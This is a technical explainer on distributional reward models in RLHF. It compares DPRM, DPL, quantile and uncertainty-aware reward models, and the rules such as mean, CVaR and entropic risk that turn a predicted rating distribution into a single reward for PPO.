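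N matters a good deal in the actual training set, which contains no real crowd ratings. The researchers took 12,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and asked a commercial language model to estimate how a wide range of people would rate each response. For each rejected response, they added to the prompt that it should be rated worse than the chosen one. The language model then rated each response again in the role of seven characters, such as a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and the update added these ratings to the estimate. The estimate has no natural N. The seven characters make up 7/8 of the final target if the estimate counts as one person, but less than 7% if it counts as a hundred.

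The last step softens targets that put all the probability in one category. Ordinary label smoothing moves a little probability to every category, which would imply that some people find a good response harmful. DPRM instead moves all of that probability to the next most likely category, for example from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.999, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0). If 5% were moved, spreading it evenly over the other five categories would lower the expected reward of a response that everyone rated helpful and harmless by 0.11, while moving it all to "moderately helpful and harmless" would lower it by 0.025.

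Because DPRM uses ratings, it can depart from majority opinion in a way that mean-and-variance DPL cannot. If all nine people find the cautious back-pain answer moderately helpful and harmless, then seven of them prefer the blunt answer, but DPRM's targets still give the cautious answer the higher expected reward, 0.5 against 0.11. Li and colleagues state that DPRM gives a higher reward to whichever response a larger percentage of the population favours. This example contradicts their statement if "favours" means "would choose", but their proof defines the favoured response as the one whose ratings are closer to unanimous approval.

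The drawback is that the designer must choose the rewards, and rating data can't determine which values are right. If the reward for "unhelpful and harmful" were −2 instead of −3, the blunt answer would have an expected reward of 0.33 after nine ratings. If it were −1, the blunt answer would have an expected reward of 0.56 and overtake the cautious one.

### Optimal transport or cross-entropy?

The usual loss for predicting shares is cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the target and q the prediction. Li and colleagues object that it ignores how far apart the categories are. In their example, 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 10% find it moderately helpful and harmless. Two models predict the 90% correctly, but one puts the other 10% in "unhelpful and harmless" and the other puts it in "unhelpful and harmful". The second mistake is worse, but cross-entropy is the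 same for both.

Cross-entropy is infinite for both models, because each gives zero probability to an outcome that occurred. If each model instead leaves 1% of the probability in the correct category and misplaces only 9%, cross-entropy is finite but still the same for both, at 0.555.

DPRM's main loss is the optimal transport cost. Each category's share sits on a line at the position of that category's reward, and the loss is the least work needed to rearrange the predicted shares into the target shares, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In the original example, one model's prediction needs 0.1 moved from −1 to 0.5, a loss of 0.15, and the other's needs 0.1 moved from −3 to 0.5, a loss of 0.35. These losses equal the errors in expected reward, since the true value is 0.95 and the two models would give 0.80 and 0.60. The error in expected reward can never exceed the transport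 cost, which is an advantage when PPO uses the expected reward.

Optimal transport has a narrower advantage over cross-entropy than Li and colleagues suggest. Their lemma states that cross-entropy is the same whether a small amount of probability shifts into one category or into another. This holds only if the two categories have the same target share, as in their example, where both shares are zero. More importantly, both losses reach their minimum at the correct shares. They differ in which errors they penalize least when the model can't fit the targets exactly.

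Optimal transport also has two limits of its own. One is that the reward table assigns −1 to both "unhelpful and harmless" and "helpful and harmful", so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss. If 40% of people find a response unhelpful but harmless, a model that predicts they find it helpful but harmful incurs no loss for that error. The expected reward is unaffected, but the model can't be relied on to estimate how many people consider a response harmful. Li and colleagues could have avoided the tie by adding the separate scores they list, 1 for helpful and −3 for harmful, which would have put "helpful and harmful" at −2.

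The other limit appears when the targets are single labels instead of pooled shares. Suppose each training example carries one person's rating, with pⱼ the share of people who choose category j. The cost of moving a prediction q to a single label j is Σᵢ qᵢ·|rᵢ − rⱼ|, where r is the reward. Averaged over people, the loss is

Σᵢ qᵢ · Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ · |rᵢ − rⱼ|.

This is a weighted average of the Cᵢ, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the category with the smallest Cᵢ, which is the median rating. For the blunt back-pain answer with its original eight raters, predicting the true shares gives an average loss of 0.875, while predicting that everyone finds it helpful and harmless gives 0.5. Training would therefore remove the person with the slipped disc from the prediction and raise the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. With cross-entropy, the true shares give the lowest average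 loss, 0.38, compared with 0.58 for a prediction that only 1% of people object.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved the general result in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, where they call this kind of loss the Wasserstein distance. They also showed that pooling a fixed number of labels doesn't always remove the problem. In the back-pain example, suppose one in eight people in the population objects, and each training target pools the ratings of a few people drawn at random. With five people per target, more than half of the targets contain no objection, so the best prediction is still that nobody objects. With six, the best prediction is that 1/6 of people object, and with eight it is the correct 1/8. DPRM pools its labels, so it avoids the extreme case, but it still needs many raters per response to capture rare objections.

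The same paper proposes the Cramér distance as a remedy. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions at each point on the line. For Li and colleagues' two mistaken models it is 0.015 and 0.035, so it still treats the harmful mistake as worse, but its average over single labels is lowest when the model predicts the true shares. Bellemare and colleagues tested the losses by training a network to predict a song's year as a distribution over 1922 to 2011. The Cramér distance gave the smallest errors, and the Wasserstein loss on samples did significantly worse, even when they measured the results by that same loss. The Cramér distance looks like the better default for a new DPRM-style reward model, though like optimal transport it would need distinct rewards for all six categories.

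### Quantile reward models

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, also starts from ratings but predicts quantiles instead of shares. The quantile at level τ is the score that a fraction τ of ratings fall below, so the quantile at 0.10 is the 10th percentile. For a rating y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q.

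At τ = 0.10, the loss for predicting 0.5 is 0.04 when the rating is 0.9, but 0.36 when the rating is 0.1. Guessing too high adds nine times as much loss as guessing too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is low enough that about nine ratings fall above it for each one below.

This loss works with single labels. For the blunt back-pain answer, one rating in eight is −3 and the rest are 1. At τ = 0.10, the average loss is 0.35 for a prediction of −3 and 0.45 for a prediction of 1. At τ = 0.15, predicting 1 gives the lower loss. A model trained at 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 would therefore predict −3 at two levels and 1 at the other seventeen. The average of these predictions is 0.58, close to the true mean of 0.5, and the distribution still shows the −3 ratings.

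Dorka used 19 levels for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The scores came from eight public datasets, with at most 60,000 examples per attribute, and were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network was a Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and then frozen. Dorka added 361 separate linear predictors on top of it, one for each attribute and level. This takes little compute because the network processes each response only once. But the separate predictors can be inconsistent, since the loss does not prevent the predicted 10th percentile from exceeding the 15th.

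PPO needs one score per response, so the attributes have to be combined. A second network, the gating network, takes the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It might give readability more weight for a coding question. The combined quantile at each level is the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

Dorka describes the result as a mixture of the attribute distributions, but averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture. Suppose everyone gives a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal. A mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, whereas the averaged quantiles are all 0.5, which matches every person's weighted score. Now suppose half the people give 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. Every person's weighted score is still 0.5, but the averaged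 quantiles put half the probability at 0 and half at 1. The method in effect assumes that whoever gives a low score on one attribute gives a low score on all of them. The mean is correct in both cases, but the spread and any low percentile depend on that assumption.

In the last step, the gating network learns its weights from preference pairs. Dorka keeps the quantile predictors fixed, treats the mean of the combined distribution as an ordinary scalar reward, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. The weights therefore reflect which response annotators chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Because the loss depends only on the mean, it does not penalise a combined distribution for having the wrong spread.

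## Does the predicted spread show disagreement or the model's own ignorance?

A reward model can predict a wide range of scores for a response for two reasons. People may disagree about the response (aleatoric uncertainty), or the training data may have contained little like it, leaving the model ignorant (epistemic uncertainty). DPL is designed to capture only disagreement, while ensembles of scalar reward models are designed to capture only ignorance. The two are hard to separate in practice. The spread predicted by URM, a distributional model, was meant to capture disagreement, but it also widens on correctly solved multiplication problems, which leave little to disagree about.

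### Contested responses and unfamiliar ones

The blunt back-pain answer is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because one person in eight has good reason to object to it. Ten thousand more ratings would give a more precise estimate of that share, but the ratings would still be split. Extra information about the user could reduce the split. If the prompt mentioned the slipped disc, the reward model could give the answer a low score for that user and a high one for everyone else.

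Suppose someone asks the same question in Welsh and the training data contain no Welsh. Welsh speakers might all agree about the answer, but the reward model has little basis for predicting what they would say. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred Welsh labels could resolve it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward models' ignorance, gives the standard way to separate disagreement from ignorance. The method trains several reward models that each predict a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances, which represents disagreement, plus the variance of the predicted means, which represents ignorance. The table shows this split for three imaginary models.

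| | Predicted means | Variance each model predicts | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer in English | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.007 |
| Answer in Welsh | −1, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

Penalising disagreement would steer PPO away from the blunt answer and hardly affect the Welsh one, while penalising ignorance would do the reverse. A penalty on disagreement protects people whom a popular answer would harm, at the risk of vague replies to any divisive question. A penalty on ignorance guards against reward hacking on unfamiliar text, but the policy may avoid good responses merely because annotators never saw anything similar. If a developer penalises the total variance and the policy improves, it is unclear which kind of uncertainty was responsible.

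An ensemble of scalar reward models can't detect disagreement among annotators. If annotators are evenly split between two responses, then with enough data every Bradley–Terry model in the ensemble gives the two equal scores, so the models agree. *RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that each response has one true reward and treats disagreement as random noise in people's choices, so any uncertainty about the reward must be ignorance. DPL and URM instead model disagreement as variation in the reward itself. The labels for a single pair of responses can't show which view is right, because a reward gap of 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 2 in the gap, predicts that 65% of annotators will choose the better response, and so does a gap of 0.62 with no such noise.

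### How much variation does DPL attribute to hidden context?

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise DPL's predictions for a whole dataset with

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]),

where μ(a) and s(a) are the predicted mean and standard deviation for response a, and the variance and the average run over all responses. An r² of 1 means that the model attributes no variation in utility to hidden context. At 0.53 it attributes 47% of the variation to hidden context.

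| Training data from HH-RLHF | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest when the data mix the two objectives, as expected if DPL detects hidden context. The synthetic experiment with options numbered from 0 to 1 gives more direct support, since DPL predicted wide distributions for the options above 0.8, the ones whose utility depended on the hidden coin flip.

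The r² values themselves are harder to interpret. For the harmlessness data, r² is 0.77 in one version and 0.53 in the other, probably in part because of the categorical version's entropy bonus. The mean-and-variance version also gives 0.53 for the mixed data, so an r² of 0.53 could come from one objective or from two.

The formula also pools responses to different prompts, although comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. If the means vary within each prompt with a variance of 1, and the predicted variances also average 1, then r² is 0.5. If the network adds a different offset to each prompt, with a variance of 3, r² rises to 0.8 even though the predicted choices stay the same.

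A similar effect may have inflated the r² of 0.89. If the means followed a bell curve and every response had the same spread, that r² would imply that annotators choose the higher-mean response in 89% of random pairs. A scalar reward model trained on the helpfulness labels agreed with annotators on only 72.6% of held-out helpfulness pairs. Overconfidence could also explain the gap.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained the single-objective models for two passes over their data and the combined models for one, to keep the number of training steps roughly equal. A second pass tends to make a model more confident about labels it has already seen, which would raise r² for the single-objective models. The r² values also don't separate disagreement from ignorance, because a DPL model that can't predict annotators' choices, for whatever reason, can lower its loss by widening its distributions.

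### URM and URME

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both disagreement and the model's ignorance. Their model, URM, starts from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. It learns from ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and outputs a normal distribution for each. Its measure of disagreement is the sum of the attributes' variances. The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs with different random seeds, initial final-layer weights and training batches. One of its measures of ignorance is the largest gap between the three models' scores, so scores of 2, 2.5 and 4 would give 2.

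Lou and colleagues trained URM in two ways. One maximises the likelihood of the ratings. If a response's ratings have mean m and variance v, and the model predicts a mean of μ, the variance with the highest likelihood is

v + (m − μ)².

If the variance from disagreement, v, is 0.25 and the predicted mean is off by 1, likelihood training pushes the model to predict a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from its own error. The predicted spread therefore reflects the model's ignorance as well as disagreement wherever the model fits the mean badly.

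The other method draws a score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty includes the predicted variance, so training shrinks the variance no matter how much people disagree. Lou and colleagues prove this and report that the spread fell to around 0.01 in practice.

Even so, the method with the collapsed spread was more accurate on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

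| Version of URM | Stronger starting model | Weaker starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before URM training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| No distribution | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Trained on likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Trained on random draws | 92.9 | 89.9 |

The version with the informative spread scored slightly below the one with no distribution at all. The version with random draws had almost no spread left, so its gain can't come from information about how opinions vary. Lou and colleagues suggest that the noise made training more robust. A higher benchmark score for a distributional reward model is therefore weak evidence that its distribution is right.

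To test the uncertainty measures, they used the likelihood version and compared familiar examples from the training data with multiplications of random numbers. URM's variance was larger on the multiplications, and so were the gaps between the URMs in URME. They list three examples of each kind. The multiplications are all correct (one is 233 × 6124 = 1,426,892), and the familiar examples had consistent ratings. People should not disagree much about any of the six, so URM's variance seems to have reflected unfamiliarity. They did not test a familiar response that people disagree about. If the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, each URM should predict a wide distribution for such a response, and the three URMs should give it similar scores.

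Separating disagreement from ignorance may not matter for filtering out unreliable scores. On 2,000 held-out prompts, Lou and colleagues improved accuracy by discarding responses with high uncertainty, whether they measured it by URM's variance or URME's gaps. But a developer who penalises URM's variance to avoid contested responses may also steer the policy away from unfamiliar ones.

### Comparing measures of ignorance

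*RewardUQ* compares four methods that give each response a score r and an uncertainty u.

| Method | Source of u |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | Spread among 20 small networks that read the same frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread among 8 copies of the model, each with its own small set of trainable weights |
| DPO with dropout | Spread among 20 versions of a DPO-trained policy, each with different units switched off at random |
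| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of a single linear layer |

Two heads in an ensemble can agree on every comparison but still differ by a constant offset, which would look like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* corrects for this with a penalty that pulls both ensembles' scores towards zero.

The Bayesian linear head computes

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where z is the language model's internal representation of the response. The matrix H adds up, over all training comparisons, how the two responses' representations differ, plus a small constant. In a simple case with one feature and n comparisons that each differ by 1 on it, u is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses, H doesn't depend on which response the annotators chose. They could be unanimous or evenly split and u would be the same, so this u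 measures ignorance alone.

Each method turns u into an interval around r. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and combines confidence with accuracy in a ranking score:

C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Here w is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, C the share it ranks correctly and confidently, and F the share it ranks wrongly but confidently. A model with w = 80%, C = 40% and F = 4% scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

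Two other measures test calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability. If a model predicts 80% for a group and annotators agree with it 70% of the time, that group's error is 10 points. Expected bound calibration error uses a predicted range instead, and counts an error only when the actual frequency falls outside it. A range of 60% to 85% has an error of 5 points if the actual frequency is 90%, and none if it is 80%. Very wide ranges would pass this test easily, but they would earn no credit in the ranking score because they would always overlap.

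The base models in *RewardUQ* were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, repeated the training on two other datasets, and measured the results on RewardBench.

No method was best in every setting, and model size and initialisation mattered most. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small heads after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and both did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model itself. Gains in the ranking score diminished as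 models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, although bound error for the ensemble of small heads rose sharply at 32 billion parameters.

A better result from an "uncertainty-aware" reward model may thus come more from its starting checkpoint than from its uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* tests no models that predict disagreement, though it mentions DPL, URM and the similar Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM). It also trains no policy, so it doesn't show which method helps PPO most.

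### Calibrated intervals in UARM

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, which predicts quantiles of a response's rating, as Dorka's model does, and then adjusts its intervals by conformal prediction. The researchers set aside 20% of the training data. For each rating in that set, they count how many neighbouring gaps between predicted quantiles an interval must span to include the rating. They then use the number that is enough for 90% of these ratings to set the interval for every new response.

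The procedure guarantees that the intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, provided that the new responses resemble the ones set aside. Reinforcement learning undermines this condition by changing the responses, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a guarantee for individual responses, but it requires unlimited data and ratings with a single peak, which excludes the blunt back-pain answer because its ratings peak at both 1 and −3.

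The quantiles describe how ratings vary, so a well-trained model should predict a wide interval for a response that divides people, even if the response is familiar. Pan and colleagues instead treat a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is unreliable. The conformal step can't make the interval reflect the model's ignorance about a particular response, because it uses the same number of gaps for every response.

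The experiments tested each method on the half of the test responses for which its uncertainty was lowest. The table gives the share of variation in ratings that the predictions explained there.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

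UARM was the best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the first two. Its mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.013, against 0.042 for the next best. Its intervals are evidently useful for identifying responses whose ratings it can predict, which is a different property from containing 90% of the ratings. This result doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among people or from the model's ignorance, since both make ratings hard to predict.

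UARM is meant for use in GRPO, where it reduces the advantage of responses with wide intervals. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem it addresses with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8, which is below the group's mean of 9, so GRPO pushes the policy away from the good answer. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM leads to less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO, but the reported experiments test only the reward model, so it remains unclear whether the method improves a policy.

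### Testing the spread on new annotators

The direct test is to have people who did not label the training data rate responses that were not in it. For a model like DPRM, the predicted share in each category should match the actual share. For a quantile model, a tenth of the ratings should fall below the predicted 10th percentile. Mean-and-variance DPL has no fixed scale, so responses with a larger predicted standard deviation should have more varied ratings.

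A few annotators can't test the prediction for a single response. Suppose 20% of people find a response harmful. With five annotators, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5), or about 18 points. About a third of the time, none of the five will object. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 64 annotators.

Pooling responses reduces the number of ratings needed for each one. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of people will give a certain rating to each of 400 responses. If a different group of five people rates each response, the standard error of the overall share giving that rating is about 0.9 points. If the same five people rate all 400, it could stay close to 18 points, because one unusually strict person affects the results for every response.

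The overall share can hide errors that cancel out. If nobody objects to half of the responses and 40% of people object to the other half, the average is still 20%. But with five annotators per response, the observed shares would have a variance of 0.064, instead of the 0.032 expected if 20% of people objected to every response. A sample of 400 responses is enough to detect that difference.

Two annotators per response can even separate disagreement from the model's error, on average. Let x and y be their ratings and m the predicted mean. If the annotators are independent random draws from the population, then

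- (x − y)²/2 averages to the variance of people's ratings, and
- (x − m)(y − m) averages to the squared error of the predicted mean.

For the blunt back-pain answer, with a predicted mean of 0 instead of the true 0.5, these averages are 1.75 and 0.25. A single pair of ratings is weak evidence, but a tester can sort several hundred responses by predicted spread and compare the averages for the widest and narrowest predictions. The first average should be higher for the wide predictions if the spread reflects disagreement, and the second should be higher for them if it reflects the model's ignorance.

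For PPO, the predicted spread also has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, because a penalty that is equal for all of them doesn't change the optimal policy. Good overall calibration doesn't ensure this. Similarly, well-calibrated confidence scores in reasoning tasks often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, according to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty in language models (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). A useful baseline is a model that has the same predicted means but gives every response to a prompt the same spread. If this baseline predicts new ratings just as well, the learned spread has nothing useful to add to PPO's reward.

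Low percentiles take the most data to check. Among 1,000 new ratings, only about 10 should fall below the predicted 1st percentile, give or take 3, so even a test of that size measures the share of ratings in that tail with an error of roughly 30%. The test also needs repeating on responses from the fine-tuned policy, which may differ from those in the training data.

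## How is the distribution turned into the single reward that PPO needs?

PPO maximises one number per response, so a developer must choose a rule for reducing the predicted distribution to that number. The simplest rule is the mean, which discards the spread. More cautious rules, such as a low percentile or a penalty on variance, keep some information about the spread and can reverse the mean's ranking of two responses. The rules also put rewards on different scales, which matters because PPO weighs rewards against the KL penalty.

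### Passing the mean

Li and colleagues run ordinary PPO with DPRM's expected reward, which is a single number like the output of a scalar reward model. Any gain over a scalar reward model must therefore come from differences between DPRM's expected rewards and the scalar model's rewards, unless DPRM also changes the critic's starting weights.

A scalar model could learn those means too, if a developer trained it on DPRM's data with each response's average rating as the target and squared error as the loss. With enough data, both models would assign the blunt back-pain answer a reward of 0.5 and lead to the same policy. With limited data, the distributional model might estimate the means more accurately, but the policy still wouldn't respond to disagreement.

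Suppose everyone gives response A a rating of 0.5, while 90% of people give response B a rating of 1 and 10% give it −3. If the reward is the mean rating, B gets 0.6 and PPO slightly favours it over A.

Li and colleagues prove that the response with the higher expected reward is also closer, in transport distance, to an ideal response that everyone finds helpful and harmless. The ideal puts all the probability at a reward of 1, so moving probability there from a category with reward rᵢ costs 1 − rᵢ per unit. If qᵢ is the predicted share in category i, the total cost is

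Σ qᵢ(1 − rᵢ) = 1 − Σ qᵢrᵢ,

which is 1 minus the expected reward. A's distance is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. The theorem is correct, but it only restates the mean in other terms. It also depends on measuring cost by plain distance. With squared distances, A's cost would be 0.25 and B's 1.6, which reverses the order.

The back-pain ratings contradicted Li and colleagues' claim that DPRM favours the response more people prefer, and the theorem doesn't support it either. Suppose everyone rates response y at 0.5, while 60% of people rate response y′ at 1 and the other 40% rate it at −3. Most people prefer y′, but its expected reward is −0.6, compared with 0.5 for y. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of y over y′ by 9. This may well be the better outcome, given how badly y′ serves the 40%, but it would count as a loss in an evaluation based on which response more people choose. The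 conflict arises only when people disagree, because if everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the mean rewards follow that order too.

### Sampling a score

A developer could instead draw a score at random from the distribution each time the policy writes a response. B would then score 1 nine times out of ten and −3 otherwise. Training would eventually cover the whole distribution, but this would not make the policy avoid disagreement.

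The basic policy gradient is the average of R·∇log π(y|x), where R is the reward and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more likely. This direction is fixed for a given response, so averaging over the random draws replaces R with its mean. Drawing B's reward at random therefore moves the policy, on average, just as a constant reward of 0.6 would, but adds noise. B's ratings have a variance of 1.44, so even the average of 144 draws has a standard error of 0.1.

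PPO's clipping makes the equivalence approximate. Once a token has become more than 20% more likely, clipping blocks further increases after a good draw, but a bad draw can still push the probability back down. The reverse holds for a token that has become more than 20% less likely. Noisy rewards can therefore slow the updates for contested responses without steering the policy away from them.

### Rules that use the spread

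Three common rules give low ratings extra weight:

- A low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, is the rating near the bottom of the distribution.
- A variance penalty takes the mean μ and subtracts a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ².
- Entropic risk is −β·log E[exp(−r/β)], a kind of average in which low ratings count exponentially more. A smaller β makes it more cautious.

The table applies them to A and B, with λ set to 1/(2β), the value at which the variance penalty matches entropic risk for a normal distribution.

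| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 5th percentile | 0.5 | −3 | A |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 0.5 | −0.12 | A |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −6.6 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.5 | −0.85 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.77 | A |

A quantile reward depends on which percentile is chosen. B's 5th percentile is −3, but its 15th percentile is 1, the highest possible reward. The 5th percentile would also be −3 if 95% of people objected instead of 10%. DPRM's six categories have only five distinct rewards, so a quantile of its distribution can take only five values. Many responses would therefore receive the same reward, and PPO would have no signal to favor one over another.

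Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a smoother alternative. It averages the worst ratings, up to a chosen share of the total. The worst 20% of B's ratings are half −3 and half 1, so B's CVaR at 20% is −1. A has a higher CVaR than B for any share below 80%.

A more serious fault of the variance penalty is that it also lowers the reward when good ratings vary. Suppose half of the people rate a third response 0.5 and the other half rate it 1. Nobody rates it lower than A, but at β = 0.1 the variance penalty gives it 0.44, below A's 0.5. Entropic risk gives it 0.57, and never gives a higher reward to a response that everyone rates lower.

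### Where entropic risk comes from

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive entropic risk by imagining an adversary who changes the predicted distribution p to another distribution Q. The adversary tries to make the mean as low as possible but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

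min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p).

The total is smallest when Q(r) is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), and its value is then −β·log E[exp(−r/β)]. For response B with β = 1, the adversary raises the share of people who object from 10% to 86%. This lowers the mean to −2.43, and the penalty for changing the distribution adds 1.58, so the total is −0.85.

The derivation connects several simpler rules. When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is too high, so the adversary leaves it alone and the reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst rating to which the model gives nonzero probability. If the distribution is normal, the reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Researchers already combine the scores of several reward models by averaging them, taking the lowest score or penalising their variance, and Hahami and colleagues show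 what each rule assumes.

B's ratings are far from normal, so the variance formula can be too high or too low. At β = 1 it gives −0.12, which is too high because the formula doesn't account for B's large deviations all being downward. At β = 0.1 it gives −6.6, which is too low, since nobody rates B below −3. Adding corrections for skewness and finer features doesn't reliably help, because for B the resulting series doesn't converge when β is below about 1.04.

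Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles because the variance estimate already has a relative error of about 71% with five reward models, and finer features of the distribution are harder to estimate. This reason does not apply to DPRM, which outputs a probability for each category, so a developer can calculate the entropic risk exactly.

The derivation also has an optimistic counterpart, β·log E[exp(r/β)]. It comes from treating the true reward as unknown and averaging exp(r/β), the weight that multiplies the reference model's probability in the optimal policy. At β = 1 it gives B a reward of 0.90, well above B's mean. This rule rewards uncertainty, so it is a poor defence against reward hacking.

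### How cautious should entropic risk be?

Hahami and colleagues also use the KL coefficient β in the entropic risk, which leaves one fewer number to tune. They note that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. There is good reason to separate them for DPRM.

Suppose a share p of people give a response −3 and everyone else gives it 1. When β is small, the response's entropic risk is about −3 + β·ln(1/p). The table compares coefficients of 0.1 and 1.

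| Share who object | Entropic risk, coefficient 0.1 | Entropic risk, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −2.77 | −0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.31 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.62 | 1.00 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, a response that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless scores −1, and a response that one person in a million finds unhelpful and harmful scores even lower. A softmax output never reaches zero, so DPRM predicts that at least a tiny share of people will object to any response. The reward would then depend heavily on whether that share is one in a thousand or one in a million, which no realistic set of ratings can establish.

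With a coefficient of 1, rare objections matter much less, and B still scores below A. B scores higher than A only when the coefficient exceeds about 8.2. The developer can keep β = 0.1 for the KL penalty and choose the risk coefficient separately.

The choice also depends on what the spread represents. Hahami and colleagues designed their rule for spread that reflects a reward model's lack of knowledge, and the adversary represents errors the model may have made. If the spread reflects real disagreement between people, there may be no error to guard against. Using entropic risk is then equivalent to assuming that more people object than the model predicts, so the choice is a judgment about how much weight to give a badly served minority.

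Dorka uses a closely related rule, the exponential utility E[−exp(−λr)]. When λ = 1/β, it ranks responses exactly as entropic risk does, but on a different scale. Dorka's ratings run from 0 to 1. If everyone gives a response the same rating and λ = 10, raising that rating from 0 to 0.1 increases the utility by 0.63, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the utility by only 0.007. In PPO, the policy would therefore gain little reward from turning an average response into an excellent one. Entropic risk avoids this because, when everyone gives the same rating, the reward equals that rating.

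### Rules for models trained on comparisons

DPRM's rewards have a fixed scale because the designer assigns them, but DPL's do not. A sensible rule for converting the output of DPL's mean-and-variance version into a single reward should therefore rank responses the same way when every mean and standard deviation doubles.

Doubling every reward can change which response the variance penalty ranks higher. Suppose the rewards for two responses are normally distributed, one with a mean and standard deviation of 1 and the other with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the first response scores 0.5 and the second 0.375. If all the rewards double, the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the order reverses. Entropic risk with β = 1 gives the same scores because the distributions are normal. Ranking by a quantile preserves the order, because doubling the rewards also doubles the quantile.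 For example, the 10th percentile of a normal distribution is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations, so it doubles when the mean and standard deviation do.

Quantiles also suit the categorical version of DPL, whose training data establish only the order of the bins. Unlike the highest mean, the highest 10th percentile belongs to the same response whatever values the bins have, provided that they stay in the same order. (Other distributions that fit the comparisons equally well could still give a different answer.)

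Exponential utility is a poor choice for either version because it depends on the offset of the scores, which comparisons also don't determine. Adding 1 to every score for a prompt divides the utilities, and the differences between them, by exp(λ), or about 22,000 when λ is 10. The KL penalty would then dominate on that prompt for no good reason. The same shift would raise the entropic risk of every response by 1, which has no effect on the optimal policy.

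### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by c:

E[c·r] − β·KL = c·(E[r] − (β/c)·KL).

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best. Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically and still produce different policies if one spreads its scores more widely.

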